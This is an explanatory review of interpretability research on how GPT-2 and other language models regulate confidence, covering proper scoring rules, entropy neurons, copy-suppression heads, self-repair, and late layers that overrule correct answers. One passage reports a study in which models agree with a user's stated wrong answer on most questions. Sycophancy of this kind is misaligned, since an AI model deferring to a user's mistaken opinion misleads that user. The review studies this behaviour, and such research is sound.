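The correction helps both groups when scored by log loss, but when scored by mean probability it helps the less confident group and hurts the more confident one. A researcher who recorded only mean probability would see this crossover and might conclude that the model should skip the correction when it is confident. Skipping it would leave the model overconfident on the questions where it assigns its answer a probability of 0.95 but is right 85% of the time.

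The sign changes where accuracy passes one half, because the factor 2q − 1 changes sign there.

### Softening a prediction over many tokens

A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so the two-way formula no longer applies directly. The simplest way to lower the model's confidence is temperature scaling, which multiplies every logit by the same positive number b, where 1/b is the temperature. A value of b below 1 flattens, or *softens*, the distribution, and a value above 1 sharpens it. In the first example, lowering 0.95 to 0.85 is the same as multiplying the logits by about 0.59.

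Guo and colleagues used this method to calibrate neural networks, choosing the temperature that minimized log loss on held-out data. For one image classifier, it lowered the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and the log loss from 1.50 to 1.04. The error rate stayed at 27.8% because the ranking of the classes did not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits always keeps the top prediction the same.

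Their formulas also show which tokens lose probability. If z(y) is the correct token's logit, its log probability after scaling is

log p(y) = b·z(y) − log Σ exp(b·z(k)),

where the sum runs over all tokens k. The derivative with respect to b is

z(y) − Σ p(k)·z(k),

the correct token's logit minus the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Softening means lowering b, so a small amount of softening lowers the correct token's probability when its logit is above that average and raises it when its logit is below. At b = 1, the dividing line is a probability of e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the prediction in nats.

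In the earlier example about the capital of Poland, the probabilities were 0.70 for "Warsaw", 0.20 for "Poland" and 0.10 for "Kraków". The average logit is 0.70 × 1.95 + 0.20 × 0.69 + 0.10 × 0, which is 1.50, and only "Warsaw" has a higher logit. The entropy is 0.80 nats, which puts the dividing line at a probability of 0.45. Halving the logits lowers "Warsaw" to 0.52 and raises "Poland" to 0.28 and "Kraków" to 0.20.

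So softening lowers the probability of a right answer if the model already favored it, and raises it if the model had given it little probability. The effect on average log loss depends on the balance between these cases. Mattei and Loureiro show that a little softening lowers the average log loss exactly when that loss exceeds the model's average entropy. The entropy is the loss the model would have if its own probabilities were right, so a higher actual loss means that the model is overconfident. In the two-way example, a stated probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.199, but the actual loss is 0.493. At 0.85 both are 0.423, and further softening would raise the log loss.

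Mean probability does not balance in this way. Suppose the model's probabilities for the three tokens are exactly right, so that "Warsaw" is correct on 70% of such prompts, "Poland" on 20% and "Kraków" on 10%:

| Logits | Probabilities | Accuracy | Mean probability of the correct token | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.52 / 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Unchanged | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
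| Doubled | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Log loss is best when the logits are unchanged, but mean probability is best when they are doubled and would keep rising if they grew further. In any perfectly calibrated prediction where the tokens are not all equally likely, shrinking the logits slightly lowers the mean probability of the correct token. The drop is proportional to the covariance between the tokens' probabilities and their logits, which is positive because a token with a higher logit has a higher probability.

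### What this changes about GPT-2

Balogh measured the crossover in the April paper as a change in mean probability, and seems to have used the same kind of score in the March paper. In March, Balogh reported that the MLP multiplies the correct token's probability by 0.85 at 7/7, but the perplexities from the same run imply a geometric mean factor of 1.10. An ordinary mean cannot be lower than the geometric mean of the same factors, so 0.85 cannot be the average of the individual tokens' factors. It is probably the average probability with the MLP divided by the average probability without it.

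On the 77,950 tokens at 7/7 in the April sample, the MLP raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points but lowered the mean probability of the correct token by 2.0 points. Accuracy rose because the MLP moved the correct token into first place on 7,674 tokens and out of it on only 3,530. With the MLP, the model would match the text more often if it always picked its top token, but less often if it sampled from its distribution.

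Softening could explain why mean probability gets worse at 7/7 while perplexity improves, if the predictions were overconfident before the MLP. This is plausible because some neurons in this MLP are known to soften predictions, and the predictions without it never had to be calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that training on log loss promotes calibration, but GPT-2's training applied that loss only to the final output. The explanation is easy to test. Without the MLP, perplexity at 7/7 is 43.5, or a log loss of 3.77 nats. If the average entropy of those predictions is below 3.77 nats, they are overconfident and softening would help. Balogh's tables do not include this entropy.

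Softening cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it keeps the tokens in the same order. It could not have moved the correct token into or out of first place on 11,204 tokens, or worsened the correct token's average rank by 4.9 places at 7/7 in March. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a few correct tokens that fell by thousands of places may have caused the change in average rank.

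Reordering could make the scores conflict even without general softening. Suppose the MLP lowers one correct token's probability from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises another's from 0.001 to 0.002. Their average probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25, but perplexity improves from 41 to 32 because the second token's probability doubled. The published averages cannot distinguish reordering from softening.

The MLP improves log loss by 0.36 nats at 0/7 but only 0.10 at 7/7, partly because it changes the prediction less at 7/7. Balogh measured the size of the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the MLP, which was 0.414 at 0/7 and 0.212 at 7/7. In its usual direction, this divergence equals the improvement in log loss that the MLP would bring if the full model's probabilities were exactly right. The actual improvement is 87% of that at 0/7 but only 45% at 7/7,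 so the MLP's corrections at 7/7 are less accurate as well as smaller.

The April paper does report a crossover in perplexity for a smaller group, the five Core neurons, which push predictions towards function words. Removing them raises perplexity by 2.4% at low consensus and lowers it by 0.4% at high consensus, so the neurons help when consensus is low and hurt slightly when it is high. Balogh gives no confidence interval for the harm, but an improper score cannot have caused it, because perplexity is based on a proper score.

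The results on factual prompts are harder to interpret. Removing the supposed knowledge neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points across 20 prompts, but this is again a change in plain probability. Log loss on the same prompts would not settle whether the removal helped, because a model that gives some probability to function words looks too cautious when only the factual answer counts as correct.

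### Grouping tokens by what the component does

The consensus level causes a separate problem, because Balogh computes it from neurons inside the MLP under test. When all seven neurons are active, the MLP adds all seven of their vectors to the residual stream, and six of these point in similar directions (pairwise cosine similarities between 0.52 and 0.73). According to the April paper, the neurons were also chosen partly by how well their vectors matched the MLP's average output at high consensus. The levels therefore separate tokens partly by the correction they receive, as well as by the state of the prediction before it.

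This can make a correction's average effect change from helpful to harmful for reasons unrelated to confidence. For example, a component might raise the score of "the" by an amount that doesn't depend on the context. If a researcher groups tokens by how active the component's neurons are, the most active group gets the strongest push towards "the", so the correct next word loses the most probability there whenever it is something else. The average effect could then go from helpful to harmful across the groups even if the model were equally confident in all of them.

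Group membership also depends on the definition of an active neuron. Balogh's April paper keeps the March paper's threshold of 0.1 but applies it to the output's absolute value. GPT-2's activation function dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs, so the April rule counts some slightly negative outputs as active. This may explain much of why the 7/7 group covers 26% of tokens in the March paper and 38% in the April paper.

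### Checking a claimed crossover

Before claiming that a correction hurts confident predictions, a researcher should check that it worsens a strictly proper score, such as log loss or the Brier score, on the same tokens with and without the correction. Gneiting and Raftery warn that differences between scores on different sets of cases reflect both the quality of the forecasts and how predictable the cases are. For example, the large gap in GPT-2's perplexity between 0/7 and 7/7 does not show where the MLP helps.

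If a correction worsens log loss but leaves accuracy unchanged, it may only have made the model too confident or not confident enough. To check this, a researcher can use held-out text to fit one temperature to the model with the correction and another to the model without it, then compare their log losses on new text. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that temperature scaling removes a major confounder when comparing image classifiers. If the crossover disappears, changing the temperature is enough to repair the harm. If it remains, the correction has probably changed which tokens the model favors, or has softened some predictions and sharpened others in a way that one temperature cannot undo.

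*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) explains that lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens improves the quality of generated text but raises log loss on human text. These methods make the output less diverse, so they leave out some of what people write. A developer who wants fluent output may reasonably accept a higher log loss, as long as they state that purpose when claiming that the correction helps.

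The researcher must also measure confidence before the correction and without using the right answer. Sorting by the correct token's probability would bias the comparison, because a token that starts at 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 but lose up to 0.99. For GPT-2's last MLP, a suitable measure is the top probability just before the MLP. Balogh used this probability only to describe the consensus levels. Grouping tokens by it and comparing each group's log loss with and without the MLP would test whether the MLP hurts the model's more confident predictions.

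## Neurons and attention heads that regulate confidence

Softening the model's predictions might explain why GPT-2's last MLP lowers the average probability of the correct token on many tokens while improving perplexity. Some neurons in this MLP change the model's confidence while barely affecting which token it ranks highest. An attention head one layer earlier acts more selectively, lowering the scores of tokens that the model is about to copy from the prompt. Researchers have found similar components in other models, and the model's confidence only partly determines when they activate.

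### How an entropy neuron works

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) introduced the term *entropy neuron* for a last-layer neuron that changes the entropy of the output while hardly changing the ranking of the tokens. Stolfo and colleagues then worked out the mechanism. They searched for neurons with long output vectors that raise or lower all logits by nearly the same amount, since a uniform shift does not change the softmax output. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a long vector with no effect should have shrunk. Six neurons in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small stood out: N584, N1611, N2123, N2378, N2870 and N2910.

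The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively to directions of the residual vector that barely affect the logits. The vector has 768 dimensions, and a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix sorts the vector's directions by how strongly they affect the logits. The effect falls almost to zero around the 755th direction, so there are about a dozen of these directions. What the neurons write there still contributes to the vector's length, and the final normalization divides by that length.

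For example, suppose the residual vector has a length of 100, all of it in directions that affect the logits. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100² + 75²) = 125, so the normalization shrinks the original part, and therefore the logits, to 80% of their former size. In the Warsaw example, the probabilities change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.13, and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 nats. "Warsaw" stays the most likely. This is nearly the same as raising the temperature, but not exactly the same in GPT-2, because LayerNorm also adds a fixed vector after the division, and that vector's contribution to the logits does not shrink.

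Raising an entropy neuron's activation can also make the model more confident. If the residual vector already contained a component of length 75 opposite to the neuron's output, the neuron would cancel it, shorten the vector from 125 to 100 and sharpen the prediction. This may be why *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found cases in which raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. The paper also describes *anti-entropy* neurons, which shorten the vector and make the model more confident.

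### Testing the role of normalization

To check that these neurons act through the normalization, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in log loss on every token. They called the average absolute change the total effect. They then measured the direct effect by repeating the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor fixed at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the output only through the logits it writes to. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect for the entropy neurons.

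The share of the effect that normalization mediates is 1 minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect. If an ablation changes the loss by 0.020 on average, but by 0.004 with the divisor fixed, the share is 80%. It was about 80% for the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. In Pythia and Gemma it was 30–40%, so much of the effect of neurons that look similar there comes from other mechanisms. The share is a rough guide because it compares averages of absolute changes and can be negative.

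Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap. One candidate is dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the one trained with it had more directions with little effect on the logits.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found the same mechanism by studying directions in the model's internal state rather than individual neurons. It identified these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent each internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Some of the directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero changed the output entropy much more than random directions did, and the combined activity of one opposing pair closely tracked the entropy. Other directions in the same space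 had negligible effects, so being in that space is not enough to show that a direction regulates confidence.

### Insurance against confident errors

Stolfo and colleagues studied N2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. Whenever its activation exceeded the average, they clipped it to the average and compared the loss on each token before and after. The neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right, but prevented large spikes where the model was confidently wrong. In one web text, for instance, GPT-2 confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and N2378 reduced the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

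Softening always has both effects, and it lowers the average log loss of a group of predictions only if the model was overconfident on them. So high confidence alone doesn't determine whether an entropy neuron helps.

Repeated text makes GPT-2 especially confident, because the model can copy the next token from the earlier occurrence. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons (N584, N2123, N2378 and N2910) changed substantially during the second copy, but these changes did not all affect confidence in the same direction. The change in N2378 kept the model from being far more confident, since clipping the neuron to its average from the first copy reduced the entropy by up to 70%. Clipping N584 or N2123 slightly increased the entropy, so the change in their activity had been making the model more confident.

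The effect was smaller in natural text. In 1,000 web texts that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, clipping N2378 reduced the entropy by at most 20%. N2870, which had been less active in the artificial test, also had an effect in these texts. It is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying the earlier text is still risky. For example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce someone else.

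N2378 seems to respond to a general signal that the text is repeating. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the main induction head in layer 5, N2378's average activation on the second copy of a repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, which removed the information about the specific next token, the activation fell only to about 8. Repetition usually comes with high confidence, but these experiments do not show that confidence on other kinds of text would activate the neuron equally. Because of the link to induction heads, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigated whether entropy neurons also regulate copying when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

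### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found a second type of last-layer neuron that regulates confidence, the *token frequency neuron*, which changes the logits directly. It raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Suppose "the" is 1,000 times as common as "Warsaw", a difference of 6.9 in natural logarithms. A neuron that multiplies these logarithms by −0.1 and adds the result to the logits lowers "the" by 0.69 relative to "Warsaw", which halves the ratio of their probabilities. Unlike pure softening, this can change which token is most probable.

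These neurons matter for confidence because an uncertain model tends to fall back on general token frequencies. In Pythia 410M, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the token frequencies in the training text (the correlation between entropy and distance was −0.63). To find neurons that control this distance, Stolfo and colleagues again compared two ablations, but in the second they held constant the part of the logits that follows token frequency. That part accounted for about 60% of the effect of some neurons in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. In GPT-2 Small, however, the entropy neurons changed the distance even more than the token frequency neurons did.

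Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M increases the output's entropy on correctly predicted tokens in ordinary text. It also moves the output closer to the token frequencies, yet it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that without such neurons the model would predict common tokens more often than they occur.

On repeated text, the same neuron made the model more confident. Clipping it there increased the entropy, slightly raised the loss on tokens the model predicted well, and lowered it by more on tokens the model predicted badly. The effect may differ because the neuron suppresses common tokens, which flattens a prediction led by "the" but sharpens one led by a rare copied word. If so, whether the neuron makes the model more or less confident depends on which tokens are competing as well as on how confident the model already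 is.

### Entropy neurons in the exception handler

Five of the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small are also among the 20 neurons of Balogh's exception handler (the earlier count of four omitted N1611). N1611, N2123 and N2910 belong to the Core, which supposedly resets the prediction towards function words. N584 and N2378 are Differentiators, which supposedly suppress wrong candidates. If both lists were random draws from the 3,072 neurons, the expected overlap would be 0.04. This comparison exaggerates how surprising the overlap is, because both searches tend to pick out neurons with large effects, but five out of six is still hard to dismiss. Balogh's April paper does not cite the work on entropy neurons.

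The overlap casts doubt on what Balogh's labels mean. Balogh characterized the Core by the tokens that its output vectors promote most, but every vector has such a list, even when the differences between tokens are tiny, as they are for entropy neurons. N2123 may promote "the" more than any other token and still promote it only slightly. This would also help explain why, in the April paper, removing the Core raises perplexity by only 0.2% even though the Core provides 54% of the length of the handler's output. Balogh suggests that the rest of the residual stream overwrites a constant offset. A simpler possibility is that much of this length lies in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. The push towards "the" that Balogh observed on the moon-landing prompt could come from the other two Core neurons, N740 and N2044.

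The seven consensus neurons may also affect confidence. N2123's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.838 with their average, so if N2123's vector lies almost entirely in the ignored directions, at least about 84% of the average vector's length does too. This conclusion is tentative because a shared offset could have inflated the similarity. Stolfo and colleagues first subtracted the mean of each vector's entries, which LayerNorm removes anyway, but Balogh did not.

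Balogh found that zeroing N2123 barely changes perplexity, but the neuron could still have larger effects on individual predictions, because perplexity combines gains and losses. A neuron that slightly worsens many correct predictions and greatly improves a few wrong ones can have almost no net effect. Training makes this balance likely, because once the model's overall level of confidence is optimal, small changes in either direction barely alter the average loss. Stolfo and colleagues measured the total effect, which ignores the sign of each change and can therefore detect a neuron whose gains and losses cancel out.

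These findings suggest that some of GPT-2's crossover comes from changes in confidence. The Core shows a crossover even in perplexity, helping at low consensus and hurting slightly at high consensus. A correction that softens predictions would have this effect if the model were overconfident at low consensus and slightly underconfident at high consensus. But N584 and N2123 sharpened predictions on repeated text, so the five shared neurons may not all soften them. Normalization alone also can't explain the thousands of tokens on which the MLP changed the top prediction.

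The test with the fixed divisor could settle much of this. A researcher would ablate the five shared neurons twice, once with LayerNorm's divisor recomputed and once with it held fixed, and compare the log loss in groups of tokens sorted by top probability before the MLP. If the neurons hurt confident predictions only when the divisor is recomputed, the harm comes from rescaling. If the harm remains with the divisor fixed, the neurons must be favoring the wrong tokens. The same comparison for the whole MLP would show how much of the drop in average probability at high consensus comes from normalization.

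### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

A more drastic approach is to remove the normalization altogether, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the divisor, which normally depends on each token's vector, with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once would have ruined the models, so they removed one normalization block at a time and continued training in between. As a control, they gave ordinary copies the same amount of further training. On a filtered collection of varied text, the models without LayerNorm had a log loss 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best version that kept it.

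With a fixed divisor, an entropy neuron can no longer shrink the logits by lengthening the vector. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this in GPT-2 Medium by ablating its three strongest entropy neurons. In the original model, the ablation reduced entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Both changes were smaller in the control, and neither was measurable in the model without LayerNorm, even though the neurons still had long vectors pointing in the same directions.

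Removing LayerNorm made the models overconfident, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Output entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, original | 2.86 | 0.019 |
| GPT-2 Medium, no LayerNorm | 2.53 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 XL, original | 2.40 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, further training only | 2.36 | 0.022 |
| GPT-2 XL, no LayerNorm | 2.38 | 0.025 |

The paper prints the first expected calibration error (ECE) as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended value must be about 0.019. With that value, the error rose by about 80% in GPT-2 Medium rather than eighteenfold. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), it rose by only 0.003. The XL control was more confident than the version without LayerNorm but better calibrated, so low entropy alone is not a sign of overconfidence.

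The loss of the entropy neurons doesn't explain all of the damage from removing LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy fell to the level of the model without LayerNorm, but a gap of about 0.06 nats in log loss remained. They suspect that the other layers also work less well when vector lengths vary widely. In the original GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons had the opposite effect on confidence from the one it had in the smaller models.

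Normalization also limits how extreme a prediction can become, because it gives every vector about the same length and so caps the logits. Without it, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 nats on an unfiltered text collection, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Three of the 10,000 samples caused this high average. They contained characters missing from the text used for further training, and the loss on single tokens reached millions of nats.

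Baroni and colleagues have released these models, so researchers could repeat Balogh's crossover measurement on GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm and on the control. If the MLP still lowers the average probability of the correct token at high consensus when the entropy neurons are disabled, some other component must be responsible.

### A head that suppresses copying

Entropy neurons soften the whole distribution, whereas attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7) lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) give the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

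The head's weights support this account. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is about to predict a token, the head attends to that token more strongly than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits fall the most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except these two steps, it still reproduced 76.9% of its original effect on the output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

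This correction depends on the model's confidence more directly than N2378 does, because the head is most active when the model already gives a high probability to a token from the prompt. If the model were equally confident in a word that hasn't appeared yet, the head would have nothing to suppress.

On average, L10H7 reduces GPT-2's loss, but it hurts when copying is right. One prompt describes John and Mary going to a store and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "John", and the head lowers its logit, though not enough to change the top prediction. Researchers who had studied only such prompts concluded that the head systematically favors wrong answers. When the model is equally confident in a copied word on two prompts, the head can help on one and hurt on the other, depending on whether the word is correct.

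L10H7 also increases the output entropy, while most heads decrease it, and it reduces overconfidence more than any other head. (According to one sentence in the paper, removing the head would make the model underconfident, but this contradicts the paper's chart.) McDougall and colleagues don't know whether the head developed to limit overconfidence or to correct naive copying, with better calibration as a by-product. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia.

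### Self-repair and what it does to ablation

Copy suppression also complicates ablation experiments. If a researcher removes the heads that copy a word, L10H7 has less to suppress, so the word loses less probability than expected. This is one form of self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that when one attention layer is ablated, another can compensate. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. Both effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, so they can develop without training in which parts of the network are disabled.

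*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple calculation in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, for a combined contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. If x is 2, the early component directly contributes 2 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6, which is its net effect on the whole model.

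McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair on prompts like the one about John and Mary. They ablated the three heads that copy the correct name and recorded how each later head's contribution changed. L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which start copying the name when the usual heads are missing. The two suppressing heads also compensate for each other. Without L10H7, the copied token is still strongly predicted at layer 11, so the second head suppresses it more.

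LayerNorm adds to the problem because removing a component often shortens the residual vector, and the normalization then enlarges everything that remains. Many researchers avoid this by treating LayerNorm's divisor as constant when they estimate a component's direct effect on the logits. Baroni and colleagues compared such estimates with exact values for all attention heads in GPT-2 Small and found that they were off by an average of 49% of the effect's size. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

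Self-repair could make a component's value seem to depend on confidence even when its direct contribution does not. Suppose an early head always adds 2 to the correct token's logit, and a later head subtracts 1.4 only if the model is already confident in that token. Ablating the early head would lower the logit by 2 on uncertain predictions but by 0.6 on confident ones. A researcher might conclude that the early head does less when the model is confident, when in fact the difference comes entirely from the later head. Ablating the last MLP largely avoids this problem, since only the final normalization and the unembedding come after that layer.

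In newer models, layers oppose one another even when no component has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. In the OLMo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger over time.

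To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of one layer's contribution before the next layer received it. The larger they made it, the more strongly the next layer counteracted it. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction, partly restoring it. They also examined the fifty directions that contributed most to a layer's output, which together accounted for a little over 15% of its variance. The next layer cancelled some of these almost entirely and strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

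These reversals depend on the token and its context. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighboring layers opposed each other on a line break, compared with 7.6 on the word "sustainability", and the number grew by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. Patrawala and colleagues did not measure whether the reversals improve predictions or vary with confidence. They suggest that the same process may counteract steering vectors, which would help explain why steering sometimes has to be very strong. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show the pattern, so it cannot explain the crossover in GPT-2 Small.

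## When late layers rescue a wrong answer and when they overrule a right one

Late layers *rescue* a wrong intermediate answer when they replace it with the right one, and *overrule* a right one when they replace it with a wrong one. The last MLP of GPT-2 Small did both, moving some correct tokens into first place and others out of it. Larger models also do both when they answer questions. Most studies focus on one of these changes and choose inputs on which it is common, so their findings can seem to conflict when they only describe different inputs.

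### False examples in the prompt

Much of the research on overruling builds on an experiment by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave language models a list of labelled examples followed by a new text to classify. Some prompts had only correct labels, while others had consistently swapped labels, so that every sports article might be labelled "business". They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets.

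With 40 false examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with 40 true ones. The model was copying the false pattern and not just making more mistakes, since on tasks with more than two labels, 40 false examples roughly doubled how often it chose the swapped label.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the answer at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. In GPT-J the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy tended to rise with true examples and fell with false ones, and the answer at layer 16 was more accurate than the final answer on all but one dataset. The paper calls this *overthinking*. (Newer work such as *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the word for written reasoning that continues past a correct answer.)

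To find the cause, they removed parts of the later layers and measured accuracy again. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was more probable than usual for that label, which cancels a model's constant preference for one label. The table gives the average accuracy with false examples, in percent:

| Model | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
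|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J shows a clear effect. Removing its late attention heads recovered 10 of the 28 lost points, while removing its late MLPs recovered almost nothing. In GPT-NeoX, removing the heads did not help.

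Removing five heads, about 1% of those in GPT-J, narrowed the accuracy gap on the 14 real datasets by 38.9% on average, whereas removing five random heads barely helped. Halawi and colleagues chose the first five using a toy dataset with three labels, where they looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. On that dataset, these heads raised the logit of the swapped label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one.

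These heads copy the label that similar examples carry, whether or not it is true. Copying is harmful here only because the examples are false. A user who deliberately redefines the labels would want the model to copy them. But the late layers contributed little even when the examples were true. Removing them lowered GPT-J's score by 1.5 points, about one standard error. On these tasks, the late layers' effect ranged from roughly neutral to harmful, depending on the examples.

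A model may answer wrongly because the right answer never formed, rather than because late layers overruled it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a user's opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. On average, seven models agreed with the user on 63.7% of the questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, logit-lens readings with and without the opinion began to diverge around layers 16 to 19. The correct option pulled ahead when there was no opinion but never gained a strong lead when there was one. The opinion therefore seems to have prevented the right answer from forming rather than overridden it, despite the paper's title, so reading the answer at an earlier layer would probably not have recovered it.

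### When an image and a text disagree

Models that read images as well as text provide a clearer case of overruling. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 5,969 questions about photographs with two nearly identical descriptions, one of which contains a single false statement. One photograph shows a yellow banana next to brown donuts, and the false description calls the banana brown. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 answered "brown", even though "yellow" had ranked first in the logit lens by layers 19 to 21 before dropping to about tenth place.

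To exclude failures of vision, Li and colleagues analysed only questions that a model had answered correctly five times out of five when given the true description. At each layer they computed the log ratio of the probability of the image's answer to that of the text's answer, which is positive when the image's answer is more probable. When LLaVA-1.6 gave the false answer from the text, this value was on average positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones.

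Their rule for finding the turning point first finds the layer where entropy drops most from the previous layer, which lies at 25–40% of the model's depth. From there on, it compares the predictions of neighbouring layers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. The *transition layer* is the one just before the largest difference.

Transitions occurred at similar depths for right and wrong answers, but in different directions. In 85% of the failures, the prediction moved towards the text. The prediction moved towards the image or held steady in 89% of cases where the model answered correctly despite a false description, and in 91% of cases where the description was true.

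These percentages make direction look like a better predictor than it is. A failure here means that the model ended on the text's answer, so if the earlier layers favoured the image, the prediction had to move towards the text. The more informative finding is that the earlier layers did favour the image in these failures. The correct answers also favoured the image, on average at every layer, so the late layers strengthened an existing lead rather than rescuing a wrong answer.

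Li and colleagues turned the analysis into a correction called CALRD, which doesn't need to know the right answer. It takes the top token at the transition layer, with probability c, and computes the share r of that probability that remains at the final layer, capped at 1. It then mixes the two sets of logits:

new logits = (1 − λ) × final logits + λ × transition-layer logits, where λ = c(1 − r).

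If "yellow" has a probability of 0.80 at the transition layer and 0.20 at the end, its retention r is 0.25 and λ is 0.60. The formula for λ combines confidence with retention, but it simplifies to the drop in the token's probability, here 0.80 − 0.20. Confidence at the transition layer matters because the drop cannot be larger than the starting probability.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after the correction when the model always picks its top token. Conflict-VQA is the set of questions described above, and PhD-icc consists of yes/no questions with misleading text.

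| Model | Conflict-VQA | PhD-icc |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 39.6 → 44.1 | 41.1 → 49.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.2 → 41.9 | 27.7 → 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 42.4 → 49.5 | 28.2 → 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.6 → 70.2 | 51.3 → 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6 → 77.4 | 60.3 → 63.7 |

Every model improved with CALRD, but the two LLaVA models still scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions, so most of their errors remained. Correcting selectively did matter. DoLa, an older method that contrasts late with early layers on every token, lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on Conflict-VQA from 39.6% to 32.7%.

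Li and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.6 with parts of the rule removed. Accuracy on Conflict-VQA fell from 49.5% to 47.3% without the confidence term, to 45.1% without the retention term, and to 45.9% with a fixed layer at 75% of the depth. Confidence alone was therefore a weaker signal than retention alone.

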